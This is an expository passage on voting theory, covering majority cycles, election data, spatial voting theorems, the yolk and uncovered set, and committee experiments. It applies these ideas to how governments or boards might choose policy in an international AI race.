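When researchers simulate voters and candidates with positions in a policy space, cycles become rarer as the electorate grows. One such model puts the likelihood of a cycle at 5% for 100 voters, 0.5% for 1,000 and 0.06% for 10,000. A small group drawn from a population with definite leanings may happen to contain an unusual mix of people, but a large one will resemble the population. Under impartial culture, the risk instead rises slightly with group size.

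### How often elections have cycled

Most elections record only each voter's first choice, which is too little to detect a cycle, so researchers have to rely on ranked ballots or surveys. The studies Van Deemen reviewed in 2014 had found 25 cycles in 265 elections, or 9.4%. He concluded that the practical importance of cycles was still unsettled. The 9.4% figure probably overstates how often elections cycle, because scholars are more likely to write about an election that cycled than about one that didn't.

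Larger datasets avoid much of this bias because researchers check every election in them. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, searched for Condorcet winners in public elections from three countries and in polls from a free online voting service. Barbaro and Kurella used surveys taken after national elections in 59 countries, in which people rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. They turned the ratings into rankings and compared every pair of parties or candidates.

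| Data | Elections or polls | Without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| Studies that Van Deemen reviewed | 265 | 25 (9.4%) |
| American ranked-choice elections, 1998–2024 | 538 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australian state and mayoral elections, 2015–2023 | 328 | 0 |
| Surveys after national elections, 1996–2021 | 253 | 1 (0.4%) |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 5,884 (26.4%) |

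An election can lack a Condorcet winner without containing a cycle, because two leading options may tie. Ties are common in small groups, which explains part of the high figure for online polls. The polls that did have a winner averaged 33 ballots and nine options. Andrew Myers, who runs the service, counted cycles separately in an earlier set of 10,354 polls. He found them in 17% of polls with at least 10 votes, 2.1% of those with at least 100 and 1.2% of those with at least 300.

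The American figure includes 28 elections of officers by the American Psychological Association. It may also include elections in which most voters ranked the same candidate first, and such a candidate automatically beats everyone else. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, left those elections out and collected 182 in which nobody had a first-choice majority. They cite an earlier study of 147 of these that found one without a Condorcet winner, a rate below 1% even where a cycle was possible.

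The two American exceptions were close contests. In a 2021 Minneapolis council election with roughly 10,000 voters, Robin Wonsley Worlobah beat Yusra Arab by 15 votes, Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225, and Gordon beat Worlobah by 73. In a 2022 Oakland school board election, Pecolia Manigo beat Mike Hutchinson by 46, Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299, and Resnick beat Manigo by 557. Minneapolis voters could rank only three of the five candidates, so some of their preferences are missing from the ballots. Oakland is the first documented cycle in which voters could rank every candidate, according to *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023).

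The one cycle in Barbaro and Kurella's surveys, in Peru's 2011 presidential election, is doubtful because it disappears when they weight the respondents to correct for under-represented groups. They also looked for cycles among lower-ranked parties, which can occur even when one party beats all the others. Of the 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates, five cycled.

Earlier work had found a few other probable cycles in large electorates. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, found one in a poll on whom Danish voters wanted as prime minister. Barbaro and Kurella count only two national elections in the literature that likely had a cycle, the Danish election of 1994 and the American presidential election of 2016.

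These results are good evidence that national electorates rarely cycle when they choose among parties, but weaker evidence about AI policy. Parties compete on familiar ideological lines, and voters have had years to learn where each one stands. Opinion on state-run projects, private races and moratoriums has had much less time to settle into a pattern, and a few dozen officials or directors may choose among these options.

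Majorities can cycle much more often in rankings of other things. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers many kinds of ranking data. In 86% of its cases, one option beats all the others, and in a further 8%, an option ties with some and loses to none. In the remaining 6%, every option loses to another, so the majorities must contain a cycle, because moving repeatedly from an option to one that beats it eventually leads back to an option already visited. Among rankings of cities, the figures are 37% and 28%, which leaves 35% with a cycle.

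### Claimed cycles in legislatures

Legislatures are closer than electorates to the bodies that would decide AI policy, but the evidence about them is harder to interpret. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020) lists several claimed cycles. The political scientist William Riker argued that amendments to a 1953 agricultural spending bill formed a cycle in the US House of Representatives. Bjurulf and Niemi reported similar situations in the Swedish parliament, and Stensholt found a cycle in a decision of the Norwegian parliament.

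Riker made cycles central to an attack on the idea that democracy expresses the popular will. Mackie's *Is Democracy Impossible?* summarises Riker's argument that majoritarian democracy has no intelligible meaning because different voting systems give different outcomes from the same preferences. Riker supported this argument with episodes from American history. In 1846, President Polk asked Congress for money to begin acquiring the northern half of Mexico, and northern Democrats in the House moved an amendment, the Wilmot Proviso, to prohibit slavery there. Riker held that the majorities on this question were cyclic.

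In *Unmanipulating the manipulation*, Mackie (2009) rejects this reading. He also re-examines Riker's claim that voters' preferences among the three leading candidates in the 1860 presidential election formed a cycle. He estimates that there was no cycle, because Stephen Douglas would have beaten Abraham Lincoln and each of the others in two-way votes. *More of Riker's cycles debunked* (Mackie 2009) covers the remaining published accounts of cycles that he could find in political science.

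The dispute is hard to settle because legislatures rarely vote on every pair of options. With a bill, an amended bill and the status quo, a chamber typically votes on the amendment, then on the winning version against the status quo, but never on the losing version against the status quo. A historian who claims a cycle must infer how that vote would have gone from speeches, party membership or other votes. Mackie makes a strong case that Riker guessed wrongly, but his own reconstructions also depend on inference. The record gives no reliable estimate of how often legislatures cycle.

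### Single-peaked preferences and the median member

The economist Duncan Black explained in 1948 why majorities can be coherent even when people disagree sharply. Suppose the options lie along a line, and each member has an ideal point on it and likes options less the further they lie from that point on either side. Such preferences are called single-peaked.

Suppose three directors of a laboratory must decide how long to delay the release of a new system, and their ideal delays are 1, 4 and 12 months. Four months beats any longer delay because the directors who want 1 and 4 both prefer it. It also beats any shorter delay because the directors who want 4 and 12 both prefer it. The median director's ideal point is therefore the Condorcet winner. The result stays the same if the most cautious director asks for 36 months instead of 12.

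Single-peaked preferences rule out every majority cycle when the number of voters is odd. Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Any two majorities share at least one voter, so someone prefers both A to B and B to C, and therefore ranks C last. By the same reasoning, someone ranks A last and someone ranks B last. But one of the three options lies between the other two on the line, and nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle option last.

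In the running example, hawks rank the moratorium last, market advocates the state-run project, and safety advocates the private race. Every option is some group's last choice, so no arrangement of the three on a line makes all the rankings single-peaked. In the earlier variant without a cycle, market advocates fear a halt more than a state takeover, so no group ranks the project last. The rankings are then single-peaked on a line from the race through the project to the moratorium.

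Hardly any large group meets the condition exactly, since among thousands of voters almost every possible ranking will have a supporter. An approximate version is often enough. In a cycle, the middle option M must beat one neighbour, B, and lose to the other, A, so majorities prefer A to M, M to B, and B to A. Only people who rank B first, A second and M last are in both the majority for A over M and the one for B over A. The amounts by which these two majorities exceed 50% therefore add up to no more than the share of voters with that ranking. If 4% of voters hold it, the two majorities can't both be larger than 52%.

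Barbaro and Kurella found this kind of structure in their surveys. In the Dutch case, fewer than 20% of respondents ranked D66 last among the three parties, and about 80% had single-peaked preferences. Across nearly all the elections, people rated parties lower the further they perceived them to be from their own left–right position. Yet describing the ratings statistically took two dimensions in 34% of the elections and three in another 49%, and almost none of these elections had a majority cycle.

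Options that look one-dimensional can also fail the test. Suppose a government can halt its AI programme, continue it slowly or sprint. Some officials may want to sprint but prefer a halt to a slow programme, because they think a slow one would provoke the rival without catching up. They rank the middle option last because they are judging the options by more than speed.

### Lining up the factions

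Preferences can also be orderly when the factions, rather than the options, can be arranged in a line. A profile is single-crossing if we can order the factions so that, for every pair of options, support switches sides at most once along the line. For example, if the leftmost faction prefers the moratorium to the race and the rightmost prefers the race, opinion changes at one point, and all factions on the same side of that point agree about the pair.

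With an odd number of equal factions and no ties, the median faction is always in the majority. In any two-way vote, each option's supporters form an unbroken block from one end of the line, and a block with more than half of the factions must include the median one. The majority's ranking is therefore the same as the median faction's. If factions have unequal numbers of votes, the decisive faction is the one where a count of votes from either end passes half the total.

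When preferences are single-crossing, the majority ranks all the options as the median faction does, so a modeller can use that faction's payoffs as the nation's. Single-peaked preferences guarantee only that the median member's favourite wins, and the majority may rank the other options differently from that member.

### Whether discussion helps

Deliberation may make a group's preferences less disorderly, even if people still disagree about the best option. They only need to come to see the options as arranged along the same line, for example by learning that the real issue is how much risk to accept.

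Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested this idea in a 2013 paper, *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*. They used deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire before and after reading balanced briefing material, discussing the issue in small groups and questioning experts. Before and after deliberation, they measured how close the group's preferences were to being single-peaked by finding the largest share of participants whose rankings fit a common line.

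The preferences moved closer to single-peakedness on average, although people did not generally agree more about which option was best. The effect was larger on issues that the public had thought little about, and among participants who seemed to deliberate more effectively. In an AI race, discussion would probably help most while a policy such as a state-run project is still unfamiliar, and less once the factions have taken public positions. Ministers and directors also have more to lose than citizens in a weekend forum, and may have reasons to keep an issue confused.

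### Why the standard race payoff cannot cycle

These conditions can be checked against a published race model. Roussel and colleagues give a safe win the value 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C. A player whose policy has safety level s, facing a rival with safety level t, has the expected utility

$$EU = P_{\text{win}}\,[s-(1-s)C] + P_{\text{lose}}\,[t(1-W)-(1-t)C].$$

The safety level is the probability that the winner avoids a catastrophe. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

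Roussel and colleagues do not discuss factions, but a rearrangement of their formula shows how factions that use it would vote. Let l be the overall chance of a safe loss, which is P<sub>lose</sub> × t. Let k be the overall chance of a catastrophe, which is P<sub>win</sub>(1 − s) + P<sub>lose</sub>(1 − t). The chance of a safe win is whatever remains, 1 − l − k. Substituting these into the formula gives

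$$EU = (1-l-k) + l(1-W) - kC = 1 - lW - k(1+C).$$

A faction therefore wants the policy with the lowest cost, lW + k(1 + C). Dividing every cost by 1 + C does not change a faction's ranking, so the ranking depends only on the ratio r = W/(1 + C). This ratio measures how much a faction minds losing to the rival compared with losing control of AI. The faction prefers policy A to policy B when

$$(l_A - l_B)\,r < k_B - k_A.$$

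As r increases, this inequality can switch between true and false at most once. If the factions assign the same probabilities to each policy, their preferences are therefore single-crossing when the factions are ordered by r. Majority preferences then cannot cycle, however many policies the nation considers. Adding the third policy that Roussel and colleagues suggest, continued development with more attention to safety, would not by itself cause a cycle.

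The result also covers lotteries over the three outcomes. Each has some l and some k, so the median faction's utility function represents the majority's preferences over them too. A nation of this kind behaves like the single player in the model, with the median faction's ratio. This suggests that, in the public opinion evidence Roussel and colleagues cite, the median member's ratio matters rather than the average level of concern. If people who already fear catastrophe come to fear it ten times as much, the nation's majority ranking does not change.

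An evenly matched race shows the ratio at work. Take two states with equal capabilities and set the model's technological uncertainty at 0.1.

| Rival's policy | Own policy | Safe loss, l | Catastrophe, k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Race | 0.425 | 0.150 |
| Race | Pause | 0.695 | 0.123 |
| Pause | Race | 0.182 | 0.123 |
| Pause | Pause | 0.500 | 0 |

If the rival races, pausing removes little of the danger and greatly increases the chance of losing, so every faction with a ratio above about 0.10 prefers to race. If the rival pauses, racing creates all of the danger, and only factions with a ratio above about 0.39 prefer it. A nation whose median faction has a ratio between these values will do whatever it expects its rival to do.

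### A further concern brings the cycle back

The three outcomes leave out something that matters to the market advocates. They fear a state takeover even if the nation wins safely, which is close to Katzke and Futerman's worry about the concentration of power. Let d measure how far a policy concentrates power in the state, and let D be the weight that a faction gives to this. The cost of a policy becomes

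$$lW + k(1+C) + dD.$$

The numbers below are invented for the running example and are not estimates for any real country. All three factions agree on the effects of each policy.

| Policy | Safe loss, l | Catastrophe, k | State power, d |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-run project | 0.2 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Private race | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Moratorium | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

The project gives the best chance of staying ahead of the rival, the moratorium is the safest, and the private race leaves the state with the least power. The factions differ only in how much they care about each of these advantages.

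| Faction | W | 1 + C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawks | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Safety advocates | 0.2 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Market advocates | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

For the market advocates, the project's total loss is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 1.25, of which state power contributes 1. The other losses follow from the same calculation, and each faction prefers the option with the lowest loss.

| Faction | Project | Race | Moratorium | Ranking |
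|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawks | 0.35 | 0.625 | 0.73 | Project, race, moratorium |
| Safety advocates | 1.24 | 1.58 | 0.38 | Moratorium, project, race |
| Market advocates | 1.25 | 0.425 | 0.58 | Race, moratorium, project |

These are the rankings that produced the original cycle, so the majority cycles even though the factions agree on every fact and each maximises its own expected utility.

If D is zero for everyone, the hawks' costs do not change, and the safety advocates' costs fall to 1.04, 1.58 and 0.34, so their ranking stays the same. The market advocates' costs become 0.25 for the project, 0.425 for the race and 0.38 for the moratorium, so they now rank the project first, the moratorium second and the race last.

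The factions' ratios are 0.02 for the safety advocates, 0.33 for the market advocates and 0.67 for the hawks. The market advocates have the middle ratio, and the majority ranking is the same as theirs. All three factions prefer the project to the race. The hawks and market advocates prefer the project to the moratorium, and the safety and market advocates prefer the moratorium to the race.

The cycle does not depend on choosing D with great care. If we raise only the market advocates' weight on state power, from zero, and keep the other factions' original weights, the results are as follows:

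| Market advocates' D | Majority result |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.16 | The project beats both other policies |
| Between about 0.16 and 0.225 | The moratorium beats both other policies |
| Above 0.225 | Cycle |

In the middle range, the factions already disagree about state power as well as about the rival and catastrophe, but the majority still has a coherent ranking. Similarly, many elections in Barbaro and Kurella's surveys need several dimensions to describe voters' preferences, but there are hardly any cycles.

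An extra concern does not always add a dimension of disagreement. Suppose every faction's D were the same multiple of its W, so that those who feared the rival most also feared the state most, in fixed proportion. We could then add a multiple of d to l, leaving two weights and one ratio, and the majority could not cycle. The hawks and market advocates break this pattern because the hawks fear the rival more than the market advocates do, and the state less.

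If factions agree on the probabilities under every policy, a cycle therefore requires disagreement along more than one dimension. Factions that disagree on the probabilities can cycle even if they have the same values for W and C. Coherent majorities also become much harder to sustain when policies vary continuously on several issues.

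## Voting on several issues at once

The hawks, market advocates and safety advocates have so far chosen among a few separate policies. But much of AI policy is a matter of degree, and a government usually has to settle several issues in the same period, such as how strictly to limit exports of advanced chips and how much safety testing to require from its own laboratories. Political scientists model such decisions with a policy space, in which each issue is an axis and each point is a complete policy.

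Let the horizontal axis be export restrictions and the vertical axis safety requirements, both measured as change from today in arbitrary units. Today's policy is (0, 0), positive numbers are stricter and negative numbers looser. Each faction has an ideal point:

- Market advocates (A) want no change, so their ideal point is (0, 0).
- Hawks (B) want much tighter export restrictions and today's safety requirements, at (10, 0).
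- Safety advocates (C) want moderately tighter export restrictions and much stricter safety requirements, at (5, 9).

Suppose each faction prefers whichever of two policies lies closer to its ideal point. Economists call these Euclidean preferences. Every faction then has a complete and transitive ranking of all the points in the space.

The median position is 5 on exports and 0 on safety, and the package (5, 0) beats every proposal that changes only one of the two. But market advocates and safety advocates both prefer (1, 2), which is 2.2 units from the market advocates' ideal point instead of 5, and 8.1 from the safety advocates' instead of 9. The package made of the median on each issue can therefore lose a majority vote to a package that changes both.

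### Plott's condition

In 1967 the economist Charles Plott worked out when a policy space contains a majority equilibrium, meaning a policy that no majority would replace. When an odd number of members have Euclidean preferences and no two share an ideal point, a policy is an equilibrium only if it is some member's ideal point and the other members' ideal points can be paired so that the two in each pair lie in exactly opposite directions from it.

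In a five-member committee, one member prefers the policy (5, 4), one pair prefers (1, 4) and (9, 4), and another pair prefers (5, 0) and (5, 9). Any move away from (5, 4) that brings policy closer to one member of a pair takes it further from the other. At most one member of each pair will therefore support the move, so it gets at most two votes and fails. The committee's majority preference is then the same as the central member's, and a modeller could treat the committee as that one person.

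Now move the member at (5, 9) to (6, 9). The proposal (5.4, 3.95) beats (5, 4) by three votes to two:

| Member's ideal point | Distance to (5, 4) | Distance to (5.4, 3.95) |
|---|---|---|
| (9, 4) | 4.00 | 3.60 |
| (5, 0) | 4.00 | 3.97 |
| (6, 9) | 5.10 | 5.09 |

No other policy is an equilibrium either. Any sideways move, however small, puts the pair out of line, and some proposal close to (5, 4) will then attract a majority. In *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (1980), McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar extended Plott's condition to electorates so large that voters form a continuous distribution. For every cone of directions, as many voters must want to move policy into that cone as into the opposite one, a symmetry that no real electorate is likely to have.

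The condition is much easier to meet when a large bloc sits near the middle. Suppose a fourth faction of moderates, with its ideal point at (5, 3), holds 30 of 100 seats, while the market advocates hold 24, the hawks 23 and the safety advocates 23. At most two of the outer factions would support any given move away from (5, 3), and together they hold no more than 47 seats. The moderates' policy therefore beats every alternative, and it would still do so if any faction's position changed slightly.

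Parliaments with a few disciplined parties can work like this. In *The uncovered set and its applications*, Bianco, Kam and colleagues (2017) estimated party positions in the Israeli Knesset on security and religion. Before 1996, the Labor Party's ideal point was the Condorcet winner. After a reform let Israelis elect the prime minister separately, small parties gained seats and there was no longer a Condorcet winner. The Knesset later restored the old system. Bianco and colleagues blame the reform's failure on the wider range of possible outcomes, although one before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

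### From any policy to any other

The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that when members with Euclidean preferences decide two or more issues by majority rule and no policy is an equilibrium, a finite sequence of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. Each policy in the sequence beats the one before it. Since another sequence leads back to the starting policy, any two policies belong to a common cycle.

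In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), McKelvey dropped the assumption about distance. Members' preferences need only be continuous, and no two members may have preferences that coincide locally. Except under extremely restrictive conditions, a series of majority votes can lead from almost any policy to almost any other, even to policies that everyone likes less than some alternative. The result covers every voting rule that gives exactly one side the power to decide, however the group splits in two.

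The three factions have no equilibrium, so McKelvey's theorem applies to them. Suppose the current policy is (5, 3), near the middle of the triangle formed by their ideal points. The table gives the distance from each faction's ideal point to the policy in force, so smaller numbers are better.

| Vote | New policy | Supporters | Market advocates (A) | Hawks (B) | Safety advocates (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
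| Start | (5, 3) | | 5.83 | 5.83 | 6.00 |
| 1 | (5, −2.9) | A and B | 5.78 | 5.78 | 11.90 |
| 2 | (15, 2.7) | B and C | 15.24 | 5.68 | 11.82 |
| 3 | (−5.5, 14) | A and C | 15.04 | 20.89 | 11.63 |

Each proposal wins two votes to one, and each is closer to its supporters' ideal points than the policy it replaces. Yet after three votes, all three factions are much worse off than at the start. The nation has loosened its export restrictions, which no faction wanted, and adopted safety requirements far stricter than even the safety advocates asked for. A unanimous fourth vote could restore the original policy, (5, 3), and complete the cycle. A fourth proposal to adopt any one faction's ideal point would also win unanimously.

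Each vote on the path works the same way. Two policies that are mirror images across the line through A and B are the same distance from A, and the same distance from B. The mirror image of (5, 3) is (5, −3), and (5, −2.9) is slightly nearer to the line, so both factions gain a little by moving there from (5, 3). The other two votes use the lines through B and C and through A and C.

The line through A and B is a median line, meaning that no more than half of the ideal points lie on either side of it. A majority will always accept a policy just short of the current policy's mirror image across a median line. If the group has an equilibrium, every median line passes through it. If it has none, three median lines enclose a triangle around the middle of the group, and the current policy and the middle are on the same side of at least one of them. Reflecting the policy across that line moves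 it further from the middle. Someone can repeat this until the policy is so remote that a majority prefers any chosen destination to it.

### Schofield's theorem and Banks's correction

McKelvey's path has to jump from (5, 3) to (5, −2.9). If policy moved there gradually, the market advocates and hawks would want to stop at (5, 0), which is only 5 units from each of them. They vote for (5, −2.9) because the only alternative is to stay at (5, 3).

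Norman Schofield's 1978 theorem is about gradual paths, on which some majority supports each small step. It gives a condition for such a path to leave a policy and return to it without ever going far away. With two issues, the condition is that the directions of change the various majorities would accept do not all lie on one side of any line through that policy. The condition holds at (5, 3), where market advocates and hawks would accept a move down, hawks and safety advocates a move up and to the right, and market and safety advocates a move up and to the left.

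With enough issues, almost every policy meets Schofield's condition. Miller (2014) points out in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* that with two issues, gradual paths under majority rule stay essentially inside the Pareto set, the set of policies from which no change would please some member without displeasing another. For the three factions, this set is the triangle ABC. Miller adds that people often mistake Schofield's theorem for McKelvey's. Cohen and Matthews relate the two approaches in *Constrained Plott equilibria, directional equilibria and global cycling sets* and note that both yield large sets of cycling policies.

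Schofield then studied how many issues it takes before the core, the set of policies that no winning coalition would replace, is almost always empty. Jeffrey Banks found an error in the proof and published a corrected treatment in 1995. Under majority rule, it takes two issues if the group has an odd number of members and three if the number is even.

Suppose a six-member board votes on two issues, and a proposal needs four votes to pass. One member's ideal point is in the middle of the space, and the other five members' ideal points form a regular pentagon around it. At most three of the five outer members prefer any given move away from the middle, and the central member opposes it, so it fails. The same holds if a member's ideal point shifts slightly. With a third issue, a position that no proposal could defeat would exist only by an exceptional coincidence.

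### Why policy need not wander

Some readers took the theorems to mean that majority rule is chaotic. Bianco and colleagues quote Riker's 1980 conclusion that, without equilibria to predict, "we cannot know much about the future at all." *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* (1982) paraphrases the pessimists as claiming that majority rule almost always breaks down, and does so completely.

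McKelvey and Schofield proved that paths exist, not that governments follow them. McKelvey's path requires somebody to propose (5, −2.9) even though everyone who votes for it would prefer (5, 0). The factions must also vote for changes that barely help them. In the first vote, market advocates and hawks each gain 0.05 units, and even a little effort spent changing the law would probably outweigh that. Finally, the factions must ignore what might come next. The hawks gain slightly in each of the first two votes, then lose badly in the third, which leaves policy 20.9 units from their ideal point.

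Law & Liberty's *Federalist 10 and the Chaos Theorem, Part I* calls the label "chaos theorem" misleading because McKelvey's result is better understood as describing what someone who controls the sequence of proposals could achieve. It also traces the theorem to a disagreement with the economist Gordon Tullock, who argued in 1967 that cycles are largely irrelevant because they stay within a small part of the policy space. McKelvey showed that cycles can extend beyond it. Tullock was partly right, though, because leaving the centre can take a very large number of votes.

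### The yolk

The yolk is the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. Its centre marks the middle of the group, and its radius r measures how far the group is from having an equilibrium. If an equilibrium exists, every median line passes through it and r is zero.

In *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (1989), Scott Feld, Bernard Grofman and Nicholas Miller use the yolk to show how far majority votes can move a policy. A policy at distance d from the yolk's centre can lose only to policies at most d + 2r from the centre, where r is the yolk's radius. This is because a majority will accept nothing beyond the current policy's mirror image across a median line, and every median line passes within r of the centre. The most distant such line is d + r from the current policy, so the mirror image is 2(d + r) from the policy and d + 2r from the centre.

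Each vote can therefore move policy at most 2r further from the centre, so k votes can move it at most 2kr further. But moving from any policy to any other that is closer to the centre takes at most two votes, and one vote is enough to reach the centre itself from more than 2r away.

The change is gradual in the five-member committee. Its yolk has a radius of zero before the shift. When one member moves by 1 unit, the equilibrium disappears, but the radius grows only to 0.22. The members would then need at least 23 successive votes to move the outcome 10 units further from the centre than where it started.

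The three factions have a far larger yolk, with radius 2.94 and centre (5, 2.94), which covers 60% of the triangle formed by their ideal points. The worked path starts 0.06 units from the centre, then moves to distances of 5.8, 10.0 and 15.2. Three evenly matched factions at the corners of a triangle are close to the worst case, which is why they are a popular example for teaching the theorem.

A government may refuse to consider a proposal that differs too much from current policy. This limits these paths further, because those that move outward fast do so by jumping from one side of the space to the other. Feld and colleagues calculate the effect for a yolk with r = 1 when no proposal may be more than 6 units from the status quo. Without this limit, a vote could move policy outward by up to 2 units. With it, the maximum is still 2 units when policy is 2 units from the centre, but it falls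 to 0.58 at 10 units and to 0.20 at 30.

The size of a real group's yolk depends on how many independent members it has and how their ideal points are spread. According to Miller, simulations with randomly scattered ideal points show that once a group has more than about a dozen members, the radius shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of their number. With several hundred members, the radius is about a quarter of its size in most small groups, so a large legislature may look almost as orderly as one that meets Plott's condition.

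This lets a modeller approximate such a legislature as a unitary actor. If one policy is more than 2r further from the centre than another, a majority prefers the nearer one, just as a single person with an ideal point at the centre would. The approximation can fail only when two policies are almost equally far from the centre. It is little help with a small board or cabinet, whose yolk may cover most of the policies under discussion.

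A large chamber can still have a large yolk if it is polarised. Miller simulates a chamber with 218 members in one cluster and 217 in another, resembling today's US House of Representatives. Its yolk is much bigger than in an unclustered chamber of the same size, and it sits beside the majority cluster rather than midway between the two. If one member moved from the larger cluster to the smaller, the yolk would move beside the other cluster. A government negotiating with such a country would therefore face a very different centre of opinion after one seat changed hands.

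### The top cycle and the uncovered set

Theorists have also tried to identify which policies a group might choose when there is no equilibrium. One proposal is the top cycle, the smallest set of options such that every option in the set beats every option outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only option in the top cycle. But McKelvey's theorem implies that when a policy space has no equilibrium, the top cycle is the entire space, so it rules out no policies.

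The uncovered set is more selective. Option x covers option y if x beats y and also beats everything that y beats. The uncovered set contains every option that no other option covers.

Four policies are enough to show the difference: the civilian state project, the private race, the moratorium and a state project under military command. As in the earlier Borda example, hawks and safety advocates rank the military project just below the civilian one, and market advocates rank it last. The moratorium beats the civilian project, the race beats the moratorium, and the military project beats the race. The military project is therefore in the top cycle, even though every faction prefers the civilian project to it.

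The military project is not in the uncovered set. It beats only the race, while the civilian project beats both the race and the military project. Nobody has a good reason to propose the military project, because the civilian project does at least as well against every opponent. The other three policies beat each other in a cycle, so all of them are uncovered.

An uncovered policy can defeat any other in at most two steps, either directly or through a third policy that beats the rival, so its supporters can recover quickly from a lost vote. According to *Covering and the uncovered set* (Miller, 2025), the uncovered set also includes every option that can win when members vote strategically under the usual amendment procedure. The uncovered set always lies within the Pareto set, so it contains none of the destinations in the worked path.

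McKelvey proved in 1986 that the uncovered set lies within 4r of the yolk's centre, and in Miller's simulations its boundary was usually 2r to 2.5r away. A large group without polarised clusters will therefore have a tiny uncovered set. For the three factions, 4r is 11.8 units, and the whole triangle lies within that distance of the centre. The bound therefore doesn't help an analyst choose between the factions' ideal points, even if the factions think ahead.

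### How many issues a supermajority can handle

Requiring more than a simple majority can bring back an equilibrium, at least in the weak sense of a policy that nobody has the votes to replace. Joseph Greenberg proved in 1979 that a group of n members deciding on m issues always has such a policy if a change requires more than

$$\frac{m}{m+1}\,n$$

votes. With this many votes or fewer, the core is empty for some arrangements of ideal points. The limit is tied to the Nakamura number from the discussion of Arrow's theorem, since the number of issues a rule can safely handle is two less than that number.

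The proof is short for Euclidean preferences. The members of a winning coalition cannot all prefer another policy to one that lies within the area enclosed by their ideal points, so a policy is safe if it lies within this area for every winning coalition. If a change requires q votes, each winning coalition leaves out at most n − q members. When q exceeds the limit above, any m + 1 winning coalitions together leave out fewer than n members, so they share at least one member, whose ideal point lies in all their areas. Helly's theorem, a result in geometry, states that if every m + 1 convex sets in an m-dimensional space have a point in common, then all of them do. Some policy therefore lies in every winning coalition's area and is safe.

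The table applies Greenberg's limit to a board of nine directors.

| Votes required out of nine | Most issues with a guaranteed core |
|---|---|
| 5 or 6 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 |
| 8 | 7 |
| 9 | Any number |

Suppose the board is again split evenly among the three factions, with every director at their faction's ideal point. If six votes are enough, every proposal in the worked path passes, because each has the support of two factions. If seven are required, the board stays at (5, 3), just as it kept the status quo in the earlier example.

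Greenberg's limit is set for the worst case, and a much smaller supermajority is often enough in large groups. In both of Miller's simulated 435-member chambers, including the polarised one, requiring 230 votes (53%) was enough to create a core. But supermajority rules also make bad policies harder to replace, and Miller warns that a large core can cause gridlock when opinions change. In an AI race, this could leave a government unable to respond to new evidence about a rival or about the dangers of its own systems.

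### Committee experiments

Experimenters have tested these ideas by paying volunteers to hold particular preferences. The classic study is Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott's *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978). Members of five-person committees earned more money the better the committee's final choice suited their assigned preferences. Fiorina and Plott compared the results with the predictions of 16 theories from economics, sociology, political science and game theory, and rejected 12.

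When a core existed, it was consistently the best predictor of the outcome. In a series of 15 committees without a core, the outcomes did not scatter across the space as the chaotic reading of the theorems would suggest, and Fiorina and Plott wondered whether "some unidentified theory is waiting to be discovered and used."

Two years later Miller proposed the uncovered set, but nobody could calculate it for most groups until computers were fast enough to check a fine grid of points. In 2006 Bianco and three co-authors calculated it for the 15 committees. Twelve had chosen policies inside the uncovered set, and one had chosen a policy very close to it. The data predate the theory, so nobody could have adjusted the experiment to produce this result. However, the sample is small, and Bianco's team already knew the outcomes when they tested the theory.

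Bianco and colleagues also report a larger set of experiments from 2008. Each participant received an ideal point on a two-dimensional grid and earned less the farther the final decision was from it. Voting began at a point outside the Pareto set. A randomly chosen participant made a proposal, and the group voted on it by majority rule, then voted on whether to continue or adjourn. Some groups had five members, who could send each other anonymous messages by computer. Others had 35 members, who used pencil and paper and could communicate little or not at all.

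In the first five-member arrangement, the uncovered set took up about 64% of the Pareto set. Moving one member's ideal point reduced that share to 18%. The 35-member groups had two clusters, like political parties. Between arrangements, the experimenters moved a few voters so that the majority shifted from one cluster to the other. A near miss is an outcome within one grid unit of the uncovered set.

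| Group | Sessions | In the Pareto set | In the uncovered set | In the uncovered set or a near miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five members, large uncovered set | 28 | 28 | 28 (100%) | 28 (100%) |
| Five members, small uncovered set | 28 | 26 | 17 (61%) | 21 (75%) |
| 35 members, first arrangement | 25 | 25 | 10 (40%) | 16 (64%) |
| 35 members, second arrangement | 22 | 22 | 10 (45%) | 13 (59%) |

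Only 2 of the 103 sessions ended outside the Pareto set, where the path in the worked example takes the three factions. The groups had hardly any formal rules to restrain them, so this is strong evidence against the idea that majority rule by itself leads to arbitrary policies. The evidence for the uncovered set is mixed. It contained every outcome in the first row, but that means little because it covered almost two-thirds of the Pareto set. In the second row it covered less than a fifth and still contained 61% of the outcomes. But most of the 35-member groups finished outside it, many of them only narrowly.

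Groups with identical preferences and rules also reached different decisions. An analyst who knew every member's ideal point could have predicted only the region where the decision would fall. A race model that assigns a country one best policy requires more precision than that.

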